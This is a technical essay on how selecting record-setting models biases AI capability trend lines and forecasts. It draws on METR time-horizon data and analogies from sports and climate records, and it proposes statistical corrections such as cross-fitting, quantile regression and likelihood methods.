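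None of these differences is statistically meaningful. Even if the errors are independent, the seven records alone are compatible with any doubling time from about 103 to 256 days. This is a problem in practice because a forecaster can defend any of the five rows, and their forecast dates span eight months.

### The same starting point with three doubling times

The period covered by the fit matters even more. METR estimated doubling times of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The first figure uses old-suite horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't measure again. For a doubling time D, a starting horizon h on date t₀ and a target T, the forecast date is

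t₀ + D × log₂(T/h).

Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 4.97 doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time in days | Days to 167 hours | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 974 | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 | 651 | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 | 442 | February 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by 17 months. METR's 95% interval for the post-2023 doubling time, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to a nine-month range of dates, from May 2027 to February 2028. The error bar on one fit therefore covers only part of the uncertainty about the date, because it is calculated for a fixed window.

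Real acceleration also explains part of the gap between the windows. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. If progress has sped up, a line fitted from 2019 onward underestimates the current pace, and its forecast date is too late. A shorter window follows the recent pace more closely, but it covers fewer models and a smaller rise in ability, so noise affects its slope more.

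METR ran into this problem while preparing its original trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that exploratory work on models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three. METR concluded that extrapolating from so little data wouldn't be robust, so it wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, which let it measure models back to GPT-2. With the longer series, the central date for a 167-hour horizon was late 2029. Under the trend from 2024 onwards, which was then based on six models, the date had a 50% probability of falling in 2027 or early 2028.

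A one-off improvement can also steepen a trend line fitted to a short window. If scores jump by an amount J halfway through a window of length L, and progress is otherwise steady, the jump adds 1.5J/L to the least-squares slope. A jump of one doubling in the middle of a two-year window therefore adds 0.75 doublings a year. If METR's post-2024 pace of 4.1 doublings a year included such a jump, removing it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 109. Even though the jump would be real, extending the steeper line would assume that another like it will follow.

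The same question arose over evidence from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities there advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest model family of each period. A jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data fairly well. METR argues against a jump alone, and dprkay's version also includes faster growth after the jump. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily determine how much faster the growth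 was.

### When the slope matters more than the level

For a distant target, an error in the slope can shift the forecast date far more than an error in the level. METR's 2025 paper illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A 167-hour horizon was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. A doubling time twice as long would delay the date by another 4.8 years, whereas it would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long.

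Measured horizons are often wrong by a factor of two, but a doubling time fitted to six years of data is unlikely to be. With eight doublings remaining, a factor-of-two error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date as much as a 12.5% error in the doubling time. If the forecast starts from Opus 4.5, with about five doublings remaining, the equivalent error in the doubling time is 20%.

For a target this close, plausible errors in the level can matter more than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human task times of a factor of 2.3, which would move the September 2027 forecast by about five months. A 10% change in the doubling time, more than any variation in that analysis produced, would move it by about two months. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which would make the forecast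 date seven to ten weeks earlier.

### The cost of starting at a lucky record

The forecast dates based on Opus 4.5 use a slope fitted to many models but take the starting level from Opus 4.5 alone. This method is simple and common, but the forecast then includes all of the luck in the latest record score.

The line fitted to the seven old-suite records of 2025 gives a horizon of 221 minutes on the day Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 4.5's measured horizon was 289 minutes, which is 0.39 doublings higher. Starting from the line gives February 2028 for a 167-hour horizon, and starting from the measurement gives December 2027, eight weeks earlier. Some of that difference may be genuine, since Opus 4.5 may have been better than the trend, but starting from the measurement treats all of it as genuine.

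Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, shows the effect more clearly. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 hours in March after finding a mistake in the curve-fitting. The table keeps the doubling time at 131 days and changes only the starting horizon.

| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Hours | Forecast date for 167 hours |
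|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 5.3 | November 2027 |
| Estimate without the public tasks | 7.2 | September 2027 |
| Corrected estimate | 12 | June 2027 |
| First published estimate | 14.5 | May 2027 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 66 | July 2026 |

Moving the starting point from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 moves the forecast from September 2027 to June 2027. At a steady 131 days per doubling from Opus 4.5, a model released at the same time as Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 7.8 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is 0.6 doublings higher. If the public tasks are excluded, starting from Opus 4.6 gives September 2027 again. A forecaster who restarts the projection at every new record will move the date earlier each time a record is high by luck, but will not move it later after a disappointing model, because that model never becomes the starting point.

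### How the projections compare with METR's November 2026 results

Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times implied horizons of about 19 hours (full series), 36 hours (2023 onwards) and 89 hours (2024 onwards) for a model released on 20 November 2026. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported that day was 27 hours. At face value, this falls between the first two projections and well below the third.

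The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones that take people the same amount of time, every horizon measured on them will be shorter, and 27 hours might correspond to a longer horizon on the suite METR used for Opus 4.5.

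Going from 320 minutes to 27 hours takes 2.34 doublings, or about 154 days per doubling over the 361 days since Opus 4.5 came out. METR reported a much faster trend in November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Someone who joined the January and November figures would conclude that progress had slowed, although much of the apparent slowdown could come from the change of tasks. A forecaster should estimate the slope using horizons from a single suite, or first measure some of the same models on both suites and put the results on a common scale.

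Starting from a model with a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, a trend that doubles every 110 days reaches 167 hours in early September 2027. Projecting from Opus 4.5 with the post-2023 doubling time gives almost the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the November horizon is shorter than the Opus 4.5 projection implied but the new trend is steeper, and these differences happen to cancel at 167 hours. For a longer target, the November trend gives an earlier date.

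The 89-day trend now looks too fast. For the best horizon to reach 167 hours by February 2027, it would have to double 2.6 times in less than three months, unless the new tasks have greatly lowered the measured horizons.

### What a breakpoint in the records can show

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by comparing how well different curves predict later scores. It used four measures: its own capabilities index (ECI), METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. It prepared the data for each measure in four ways: records at release, main numbered releases, daily values of the running maximum, and daily values interpolated between records.

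It then fitted eight curves to the earliest models' scores, measured how well they predicted scores over the next six months, added another observation and repeated the process. The eight included a single straight line, a line with one possible break, several curves that keep steepening, and separate lines for non-reasoning models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This tests the curves better than comparing how closely each fits past data, because a more flexible curve has an advantage in that comparison.

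Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then growth two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained models heavily, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

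Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. The version using numbered releases is the most informative about record-value bias, because luck on the test doesn't affect which models enter the fit. If the acceleration had come only from selecting lucky scores, it should have weakened or disappeared in that version. The other three versions all depend on which models set records, so their agreement is weaker evidence against that bias.

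A breakpoint fitted to record points alone can show only that the best measured score began to rise faster, which could have several causes. The true pace of improvement may have increased, or there may have been a single jump. The line could also have steepened because more models were competing, scores became noisier, or more tries went into each score.

Growth in the number of competitors can't easily explain the break in METR's horizon trend. With ten contenders and model-specific noise of a quarter of a doubling, doubling the number of contenders every year raises the record through luck by only about 0.08 doublings a year. METR's 196-day and 89-day trends differ by more than two doublings a year.

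Record scores also give only a rough date for a break in the trend. If one record comes in November and the next in June, two separate lines fit the records equally well wherever the break is placed between those months. A claim that a particular model or training method caused the change needs evidence from models that didn't set records, such as whether non-reasoning models released during the gap were already improving faster.

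Finding a break in the trend also doesn't settle what happens next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four trend shapes on METR's current suite and finds that they fit about equally well and give similar values for the past but very different forecasts. Epoch AI likewise found that several steepening curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, and concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster with good evidence of acceleration therefore still has to choose between a new constant rate and a rate that keeps rising, and record scores so far provide little basis for that choice.

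## Checking whether a published trend is inflated

Someone who doubts a published trend can start with arithmetic, then run a simulation, and pay for new measurements only if the question is still open. Counting records also takes little effort, but it mainly addresses the narrower question of whether the models have improved at all.

### A rough calculation for METR's trend

The calculation requires the number of candidates, the total rise and the noise specific to each model. METR's older series has 33 models and spans 2,475 days, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At METR's estimate of 196 days per doubling, that is 12.6 doublings, or an average improvement of 0.38 doublings per model.

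For the noise, we can start with a standard deviation of half a doubling. This fits the uncertainty of a factor of 2 in either direction that METR (2026) often finds from the choice of tasks. The Gumbel formula from Franke and colleagues needs the scale s, which is 0.5/1.28 = 0.39. Once the series has settled,

record rate = 1 − e^(−0.38/0.39) = 0.623

offset = −0.39 × ln 0.623 = 0.18 doublings.

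At 196 days per doubling, the records run about 36 days, or 0.18 doublings, ahead of the true trend. Over a rise of 12.6 doublings, this offset makes the slope between the first and last points about 1.5% too steep. A least-squares line through the expected running maximum would be only 0.4% too steep, because the offset builds up early.

Larger errors are plausible near the top of the task suite. When METR published its wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the error for every model had a standard deviation of one doubling, the offset would be 0.74 doublings, or about 146 days. The slope from first to last would then be 6% too steep, and the least-squares slope would be 2% too steep.

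These figures assume evenly spaced releases, Gumbel noise, and scatter that comes entirely from measurement error specific to each model. The last assumption overstates the bias in an estimate of the best available model, because some of the scatter is real differences in ability and some of the error is shared between models. Assuming Gumbel noise also overstates the bias if the true noise is closer to normal. But assuming even spacing understates it, because METR measured only three models from before 2023 and thirty from the following three years. When releases are closer together, the trend rises less between them, so a model is more likely to set the record by luck.

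The same calculation gives a much larger relative overstatement for a noisy benchmark on which models improve slowly. If 33 models truly improve by 10 percentage points in total, and each model's own noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the last record is 9.7 points too high on average. The chart then rises by 19.7 points, and the slope from first to last is nearly twice the true one. With normal noise, the overstatement would be about 7 points, which is still large. The relative overstatement is larger than for METR's series because the true rise is only two standard deviations of the noise, compared with 25 for METR's series when its noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling.

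A forecaster looking at that chart would see the observed rise of 19.7 points, not the true rise of 10. Using the observed rise in the formula overstates the rate of progress, so the estimated bias is too small, at 7.5 points. Subtracting that from the observed rise leaves 12.2 points, and repeating the calculation with this figure gives a bias of 9.1. Further rounds approach 9.7. For METR's series, repeating the calculation barely changes the estimate.

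### Simulating a trend whose slope is known

A simulation that uses the real release dates and the published frontier rule can estimate the bias. The forecaster chooses a true slope, places each model on a line with that slope at its release date, and adds random true spread and noise specific to each model. The forecaster then keeps only the models that the rule would have kept, fits a line in the published way, and records its slope. After a thousand repetitions, the bias is the average recovered slope minus the chosen one. If the recovered slopes typically vary by 5%, their average is accurate to about 0.2%.

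METR almost certainly selects the models in its trend by "record at release", so that is the rule to copy in the simulation. The old-suite horizons, taken in order of release, include 17 records, the same as the number of models METR counts as SoTA. The analysis code and raw data are public, so an outsider can run METR's fit on the simulated horizons.

Two control runs help interpret the result. Fitting the trend line to all the simulated models, not just the record-setters, should recover the chosen slope. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake. Running the simulation with real differences between models but no noise in their individual scores shows how much of the excess slope comes from better models setting the records and how much comes from luck.

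With Gumbel noise, the lottery-ticket argument gives a rough idea of the result. It works for any spacing, as long as each model gets a number of tickets that matches its place on the trend. The offset of a new record is still −s times the logarithm of the latest model's share of all tickets issued so far. The next table applies this formula to METR's models at their approximate release dates, with a least-squares line through the 17 records. The true doubling time is taken to be 196 days for the line from 2019 and 165 days, METR's old-suite estimate, for the line from 2023. The last column is for the whole series.

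| Own noise, in doublings | Excess slope, line from 2019 | Excess slope, line from 2023 | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 3% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 14 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 27% | 10 |

With half a doubling of noise, the excess is 6%, compared with 0.4% for evenly spaced models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out more than a year apart, so each was far enough ahead of the last to set a record without luck. From March 2023, METR's series has a new model every 34 days on average. A trend that doubles every 196 days rises by only 0.17 doublings in that time, so luck matters more in setting records, and by late 2025 a new record is about 0.6 doublings too high. The three early models have a large influence on the line because they are so far from the rest. Their scores have almost no selection bias while the later records are inflated, so the fitted line is too steep.

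If the slope is 6% too steep, the true doubling time is about 207 days instead of 196, which is within METR's 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. Each model's own noise, as estimated from METR's repeated measurements, was nearer a quarter of a doubling, which implies a slope error of about 2%. Record-value bias is therefore probably a small part of the uncertainty in the long trend, but it could matter more in the trend from 2023.

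Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling roughly every 110 days. If horizons doubled at that pace and METR kept testing a model every 34 days, the settled offset at half a doubling of noise would be about 26 days, compared with 78 days at 196 days per doubling.

The forecaster can also run the simulation with several possible true doubling times, such as 190, 200, 210 and 220 days, and see which one produces the published figure on average. This avoids assuming that the published slope is the true one.

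A simulation gives a precise answer even when its noise estimates are wrong, so it should cover a range of noise levels. If it starts from finished horizon estimates, it also can't detect errors made in producing them. In a 2026 analysis, METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, or 0.62 doublings. If the older horizons stayed the same, a drop of that size would shrink the total rise in doublings by about 5%. This is about as large as the selection effect when the noise is half a doubling.

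### Measuring the record holders again

If luck helped some models set records, their scores should fall on average when someone retests them. Changes in the test also affect scores, so the evaluator should retest other models at the same time and subtract the average change across all models, including the record holders. Subtracting the average change for only the other models would exaggerate the bias, because those models had slightly bad luck on average and their scores should rise.

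When METR moved from its Vivaria software to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, which provides a small test of record-value bias. Four of the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had set records at release, and their horizons fell by an average of 0.23 doublings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not set a record, and its horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, or 0.43 doublings. Across all five models the average fall was 0.10 doublings, 0.13 less than for the record holders.

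Selection would produce a difference in this direction and of roughly this size if each model's own noise were about a quarter of a doubling. But the comparison depends entirely on Sonnet 4.5, the only model of the five that didn't set a record. The falls for GPT-4o and o3 may also have come from the prompts and tools in Vivaria, which suited those two models better.

The results from the new task suite show no such sign. Among the 2025 models whose old and new horizons METR published side by side, the four record setters' horizons rose by an average of 0.31 doublings, while the horizon of Claude Opus 4, which had not set a record, rose by 0.23. The two suites share some tasks, which may have hidden some of the effect.

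A convincing test would need many more models. Suppose luck raised the record holders' measured horizons by 0.2 doublings relative to the others, and the change in each model's horizon between measurements has a standard deviation of 0.39 doublings, as in the software comparison. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 30 models in each group. If the second measurement added almost no noise, about 15 in each group would be enough. METR's old series has 17 record setters and 16 others, but some of them are no longer available. A cheap benchmark with many open-weight models would suit this check better, because anyone can download those models and run them again.

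The evaluator should use both the old questions and new ones, since a fall on new questions alone could also come from memorisation.

A fall in the record holders' scores on a retest shows that the slope was too steep only if the later scores fall more than the early ones. METR's trend became steeper with its new task suite. Correcting an inflated slope would make it shallower, but the change of tasks probably explains most of the increase.

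### Comparing records with what luck would produce

Sports statisticians have long had to ask whether a run of records could occur without any underlying improvement. In *Trends and random fluctuations in athletics*, Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2002) estimated the range of records expected without systematic progress, then compared it with the actual results. They found systematic improvement in only 4 of 22 disciplines.

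Their longer study, *Evolution of athletic records*, explains the method. For men's events at the German championships, they took the winning results from 1973 to 1984 and computed the mean and standard deviation for each discipline. They then predicted the best result of the next 12 years, assuming that nothing had changed. For normally distributed results, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than the mean.

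| Event | Mean, 1973–1984 | Standard deviation | Predicted best, 1985–1996 | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 10.35 s | 0.12 s | 10.15 s | 10.16 s |
| 110-metre hurdles | 13.91 s | 0.20 s | 13.58 s | 13.05 s |
| Discus | 62.23 m | 2.29 m | 65.96 m | 69.02 m |

The best 100-metre time was almost exactly what luck alone would produce, even though it beat the earlier average by nearly two-tenths of a second. The results in the hurdles, the discus, and the 20- and 50-kilometre walks were much too good to be explained by luck alone.

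The same study repeated the test with the world's best results each year, using the 1980s to predict the 1990s. In 11 of 19 disciplines, the actual best was more than two standard errors from the prediction. The discus and the hammer were worse than predicted, and the other nine showed clear improvement.

A forecaster can apply this method to a benchmark by using the scores of earlier models to predict the highest score among later ones. The forecaster needs all the scores from the earlier period, because the records alone don't show how much ordinary scores vary. If the earlier models were improving, the standard deviation of their scores includes some of that improvement, and the predicted best score is too high. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with linear trends removed, but found only marginal differences.

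The study acknowledges that a growing number of competitors could also produce a result better than the prediction. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, notes that some athletic records moved in large jumps and thinks this is probably best explained by certain drugs being introduced or banned. Long-distance running times improved drastically after runners began blood doping with erythropoietin. In throwing events, almost no records were set once urine tests could detect anabolic drugs.

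Counting records needs even less information, because the expected number among equal competitors doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, used this to look for warming. For each calendar day at each weather station, they counted how often the maximum temperature beat that of every earlier year since 1976. Thirty years without warming should produce an average of 3.98 records by their approximation.

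They also counted records backwards from 2005. In a warming climate, a series read backwards has a falling trend, so it should contain fewer high records than a stable climate would produce. The backward count is a useful control because it has the same noise and rounding as the forward count.

| Daily maximum temperatures, 1976–2005 | Expected without warming | Counted forwards | Counted backwards |
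|---|---|---|---|
| 187 European stations | 3.98 | 4.24 | 3.71 |
| 207 US stations, allowing for rounding | 3.75 | 3.86 | 3.66 |

The European excess of 0.26 records is small compared with the standard deviation of a single series, which is about 1.5. Wergen and Krug could detect it only because they had roughly 68,000 series. Nearby stations and neighbouring days have similar weather, so Wergen and Krug estimate that these are equivalent to 400 to 500 independent series. With that many, the excess is still more than three standard errors. By 2005, a station had about 17 high-temperature records a year, and Wergen and Krug attribute about 5 of these to warming.

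The American thermometer readings were rounded to whole degrees Fahrenheit, which creates ties. If a new record must beat the old one, not just equal it, ties reduce the number of records. When the rounding step d is small compared with the standard deviation σ, the chance that the nth reading sets a record falls from 1/n to about (1 − d/σ)/n. Here d was 0.56°C and σ was 4.9°C, so the expected number of records fell from 3.98 to 3.75. Compared with the uncorrected 3.98, the 3.86 records at American stations would have looked like a slight cooling.

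Rounding also affects benchmark scores. On a 100-question test where models score about 50%, possible scores are 1 point apart and luck in the answers has a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected number of records among 30 equal models is then about 3.6. Wergen's review shows that the effect of rounding depends on the tail of the noise. With heavy tails, rounding eventually makes no difference, but with bounded noise it makes new records extremely rare. A benchmark near its ceiling is closer to the bounded case because no model can beat a perfect score.

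METR's data contain 17 records, about eight standard deviations more than the roughly four expected from 33 equally capable models. Going through the models in reverse order from Opus 4.5 gives only one record, because no earlier model had a longer time horizon.

The count also helps to choose between the noise levels in the simulation table. The 17 records are close to the 18 expected with a quarter of a doubling of noise, about one and a half standard deviations above the 14 expected with half a doubling, and about three above the 10 expected with a full doubling. This is evidence against the largest bias estimates, although METR's preference for promising models also raises the count.

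Interpreting a count of records requires knowing how many attempts there were, because a list that leaves out enough failed attempts can make luck look like steady progress. Wergen names the unknown number of attempts as a major difficulty in athletics, where historical leaderboards usually keep only the best performances. In METR's list of ten models from 2025, seven set records, and ten equally capable models would set at least seven only 0.3% of the time. Adding five weaker models that METR also measured that year, none of which set a record, raises the chance to 1.3%.

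Record counts are also poor at detecting slow improvement. The slow, noisy benchmark with 33 models would produce about 5.5 records on average, compared with 4.1 if all the models were equally good. The difference is less than one standard deviation, so a single chart would rarely reveal the real 10-point gain. If a count is close to the no-improvement figure, luck could explain the records, but models may still be improving.

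Reducing the noise makes the same trend easier to detect. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (Wergen, Hense and Krug, 2012) examined monthly averages from 1,217 American stations between 1960 and 2010. Their standard deviation was 1.88°C, compared with about 5°C for daily readings, and the effect of warming on the number of records was much more pronounced. Averaging several runs of each model should likewise make a benchmark trend easier to detect, though it doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions.

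A high count of records can result from fast improvement or from low noise. Wergen and Krug's map of central Europe shows unusually many high-temperature records in southern France, which had warmed exceptionally fast, and over the North Sea, where temperatures varied less. Two benchmarks can likewise have very different numbers of records even if models improve equally fast on both, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of the noise to infer the slope from the count.

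## Fitting a trend without selecting on noise

When the checks suggest that luck has biased a trend, or can't rule it out, the forecaster needs a fitting method that doesn't favor lucky scores. Some methods fit the trend to scores that exclude the luck that made a model a record holder. Others estimate the luck and the trend together. The methods require different data, and they don't all measure the same thing.

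### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

To select and score models on different questions, the forecaster randomly splits the questions into two halves and scores every model on each. The forecaster picks the models that set a record on the first half when they were released, then fits the trend line to those models' scores on the second half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two slopes, a method called cross-fitting, uses all the data. Repeating the process with new random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

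The ten equally good models in the earlier example have a true level of 60% on a 600-question test. If the test is split into halves of 300 questions, a model's score on each half has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The highest score on the first half averages 64.4%, but the model that achieved it averages 60% on the second half, because lucky answers to one set of questions don't help with another.

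An error that appears in both halves survives the split. Suppose the forecaster splits repeated runs on the same questions instead. Model i's score on half h is then

sᵢₕ = aᵢ + qᵢ + rᵢₕ,

where a is the model's true ability, q is the error from questions that happen to suit it, and r is the luck in its answers. If q has a standard deviation of 1 point and r of 2 points, the best of ten equal models scores 3.44 points too high on the first half, with 2.75 points coming from r and 0.69 from q. On the second half r averages zero, but the questions are the same, so the 0.69 points remain. Splitting by question would remove them too, as long as closely related questions stay in the same half. A prompt that suits one model would still help it in both halves.

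On real leaderboards, the luck that a split removes can exceed the gap between the top models. In the half-splits for *SOTA or Luck?*, the top model's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average across 14 benchmarks.

Splitting has a cost, because half a test is worse at identifying the best model. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give an identity that shows what the forecaster loses. They study experiments in which a manager picks the treatment with the best result, and they distinguish two errors. The selective winner's curse is the winner's score minus the winner's own true value. The global winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option. The difference between them is regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one:

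selective − global = regret.

In the earlier example of ten models with a true spread of 4 points and 2 points of noise, the top score exceeds the top scorer's true ability by 1.38 points on average and the best model's true ability by 0.73 points, so the top scorer's true ability is on average 0.65 points below the best model's. Choosing a model on half the questions doubles the noise variance, so the chosen model's true ability averages 65.0%, compared with 66.2% for the best of the ten. The chosen model's score on the other half is right on average for that model, but 1.1 points too low as an estimate of the best model's ability. This error is larger than the 0.7 points by which the ordinary top score was too high.

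Berman and colleagues found no method that was best in every case. In their simulations of two treatments, cross-fitting gave the least bias when the treatments were equally good. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, the uncorrected score did best. For trend fits, this suggests using cross-fitting when the leading models are close together and uncorrected scores when each record holder is far ahead of the previous one.

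METR's suite would be hard to split by task. It has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so each half would have about 15 of these, too few to estimate the horizons of the strongest models precisely.

### Fitting every model or a high quantile

A line through all the models avoids selecting on scores but describes the average model. A forecaster interested in stronger models can fit a high quantile instead, such as the 90th percentile. Quantile regression does this by penalising errors unequally. For a quantile τ, a score at distance d from the line adds

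τ × d if it lies above the line, and (1 − τ) × d if it lies below.

With τ = 0.9, quantile regression penalizes a score above the line nine times as much as one equally far below it, so about nine-tenths of the scores fall below the fitted line.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) relates a high quantile of benchmark scores to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It doesn't fit the trend to the highest scores because the number of models varies between levels of compute and over time. The highest score would depend partly on how many models developers happened to train, how hard they searched for good settings and how many weak runs they discarded. A quantile doesn't rise just because more models come from the same distribution.

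Noise still raises a high-quantile line slightly. With a true spread of 4 points and 2 points of noise, the 90th percentile of the scores is 65.7%, while the 90th percentile of true ability is 65.1%. But this 0.6-point gap stays the same however many models there are, so it doesn't bias the slope unless the noise or the spread changes.

The small, cheap models that can flatten a line fitted to all models also distort a quantile. Suppose developers release ten large models each year, with a true spread of 4 points, and the average ability of these models rises from 60% in the first year to 70% in the second. In the second year, they also release 30 small models that average 50%, with the same spread.

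| Measure of true ability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 60.0% | 55.0% | −5.0 |
| 90th percentile of all models | 65.1% | 71.0% | +5.9 |
| Best model | 66.2% | 76.2% | +10.0 |

The large models improved by 10 points, but the average fell and the 90th percentile rose by only 5.9. The small models don't affect the ability of the best model, because none of them comes close to it. Replacing the maximum with a quantile therefore makes the trend sensitive to the number of weak models instead of the number of strong ones.

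The remedy is to decide in advance which models to include, for example only those above a certain size or price. *Prescriptive Scaling* avoids much of the problem by comparing models that used similar amounts of compute. The forecaster can also fit the line to one period, extend it, and check that about 90% of the next period's models fall below it and that this isn't due to a change in the mix. None of this helps with a short series. In METR's older data, only about three of the 33 models would lie above a 90th-percentile line, so a few scores would largely determine its slope.

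### Using the models that fell short

A forecaster may have exact scores only for the record holders but know which other models people tested and when. Each failure carries some information, because the model scored no higher than the record at the time. The likelihood, which measures how probable the whole history is under a given trend, uses both kinds of evidence:

L(a, b, σ) = ∏ f(yᵢ − a − btᵢ) over the records × ∏ F(Mᵢ − a − btᵢ) over the other models.

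Here yᵢ is a record score, tᵢ is a model's release date, and Mᵢ is the record that model i failed to beat. The scatter around the trend has density f, distribution function F and standard deviation σ. The forecaster chooses the intercept a, slope b and σ to maximize L. A steep line makes a long run of failures improbable, so including the failures lowers the fitted slope.

The ten scores listed at the start show how much difference this makes. Three of them were records: 59% in month 1, 61.5% in month 2 and 63% in month 5. The table assumes normally distributed scatter with a known standard deviation of 2 points.

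| Fit | Slope, in points per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares through the three records | 0.88 | not valid, because of selection |
| Likelihood with three records and seven failures | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| Least squares through all ten scores | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The likelihood estimate is this close to the true slope of zero partly by chance, as its standard error shows, but the method removed the spurious rise without using the seven lower scores. It fails when developers don't disclose models that fall short of the record. If those seven models were missing from the list, every remaining model would be a record holder, the likelihood would reduce to least squares, and the slope would return to 0.88.

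It also depends on the assumed shape of the noise and on the models' errors being independent. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* describes a later method that allows for dependent results and averages that shift over time. The method approximates the likelihood by repeated simulation, and the paper uses Olympic high jump records as its example. A similar approach could allow for errors shared by successive models from one developer.

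The slope b describes how the average candidate's score changes over time. The scatter σ combines true differences between candidates with noise, and we can't separate the two using record scores alone. Estimating the best available model's true score therefore requires a separate estimate of the noise.

In 1988, R. L. Smith proposed forecasting records by maximum likelihood. In 2014, Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* applied his approach to the best men's marathon of each year since 1988, 27 results of which ten were world records. With a straight trend and Gumbel noise, it forecast that the best time of the year would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037. That analysis treated each non-record year as censored at the year's own best time, whereas the likelihood above uses the record standing that year. The fitted trend followed the world records closely and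 lay above an ordinary line through the yearly best speeds, so it doesn't describe a typical year's best.

Records alone may contain too little information even when the likelihood is right. *Modelling record times in sport with extreme value methods* (2016) examines women's 1,500- and 3,000-metre races from 1972 to 1992, for which both the yearly best times and the records are available. The number of records showed that runners were improving, but the analysis needed other information about the trend to separate that improvement from the rise that any series of records shows. For the 400-metre freestyle, where yearly bests were hard to find, it used the times of Olympic champions, which exist whether or not anyone breaks the world record. The scores of developers' flagship models could play the same role for AI.

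The same study also handles cases where nobody knows how many attempts there were. It treats results that beat the current record as random events whose rate λ(t) changes with the trend. The chance that a record set at t₀ still stands at t₁ is then

exp(−∫ λ(t) dt), integrated from t₀ to t₁.

This method replaces the list of failures with an assumption about how often good attempts occur. If that rate is growing because more developers are competing, but the fit assumes it's constant, the estimated improvement will wrongly include the effect of the extra attempts.

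### Pulling noisy scores toward the trend

A hierarchical fit assumes that models' true abilities scatter around a common trend, then estimates each ability from both the model's score and the trend:

estimated ability = trend + w × (score − trend), with w = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²),

where σᵤ is the true spread and σₑ is the own noise. In the example with a spread of 4 points and 2 points of noise, w is 16/20, or 0.8. A top score of 66.9% is 6.9 points above the trend of 60%, so the estimate is 60 + 0.8 × 6.9 = 65.5%. This is exactly the average true ability of the highest-scoring model in that example. Selection doesn't bias the estimate, because the calculation already counts part of every high score as luck.

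The same calculation gives a less extreme starting point for a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes on METR's old suite was 0.39 doublings above the 221 minutes on the line through the 2025 records. If true spread and own noise are both a quarter of a doubling, w is one half and the estimate is 253 minutes. Starting from 253 minutes rather than the measured 289 makes the forecast date about four weeks later. If own noise is instead half a doubling, w is one fifth and the estimate is 233 minutes. Both estimates are probably a little high because the line passes through record scores. A full hierarchical fit avoids this by estimating the trend from all the models at once.

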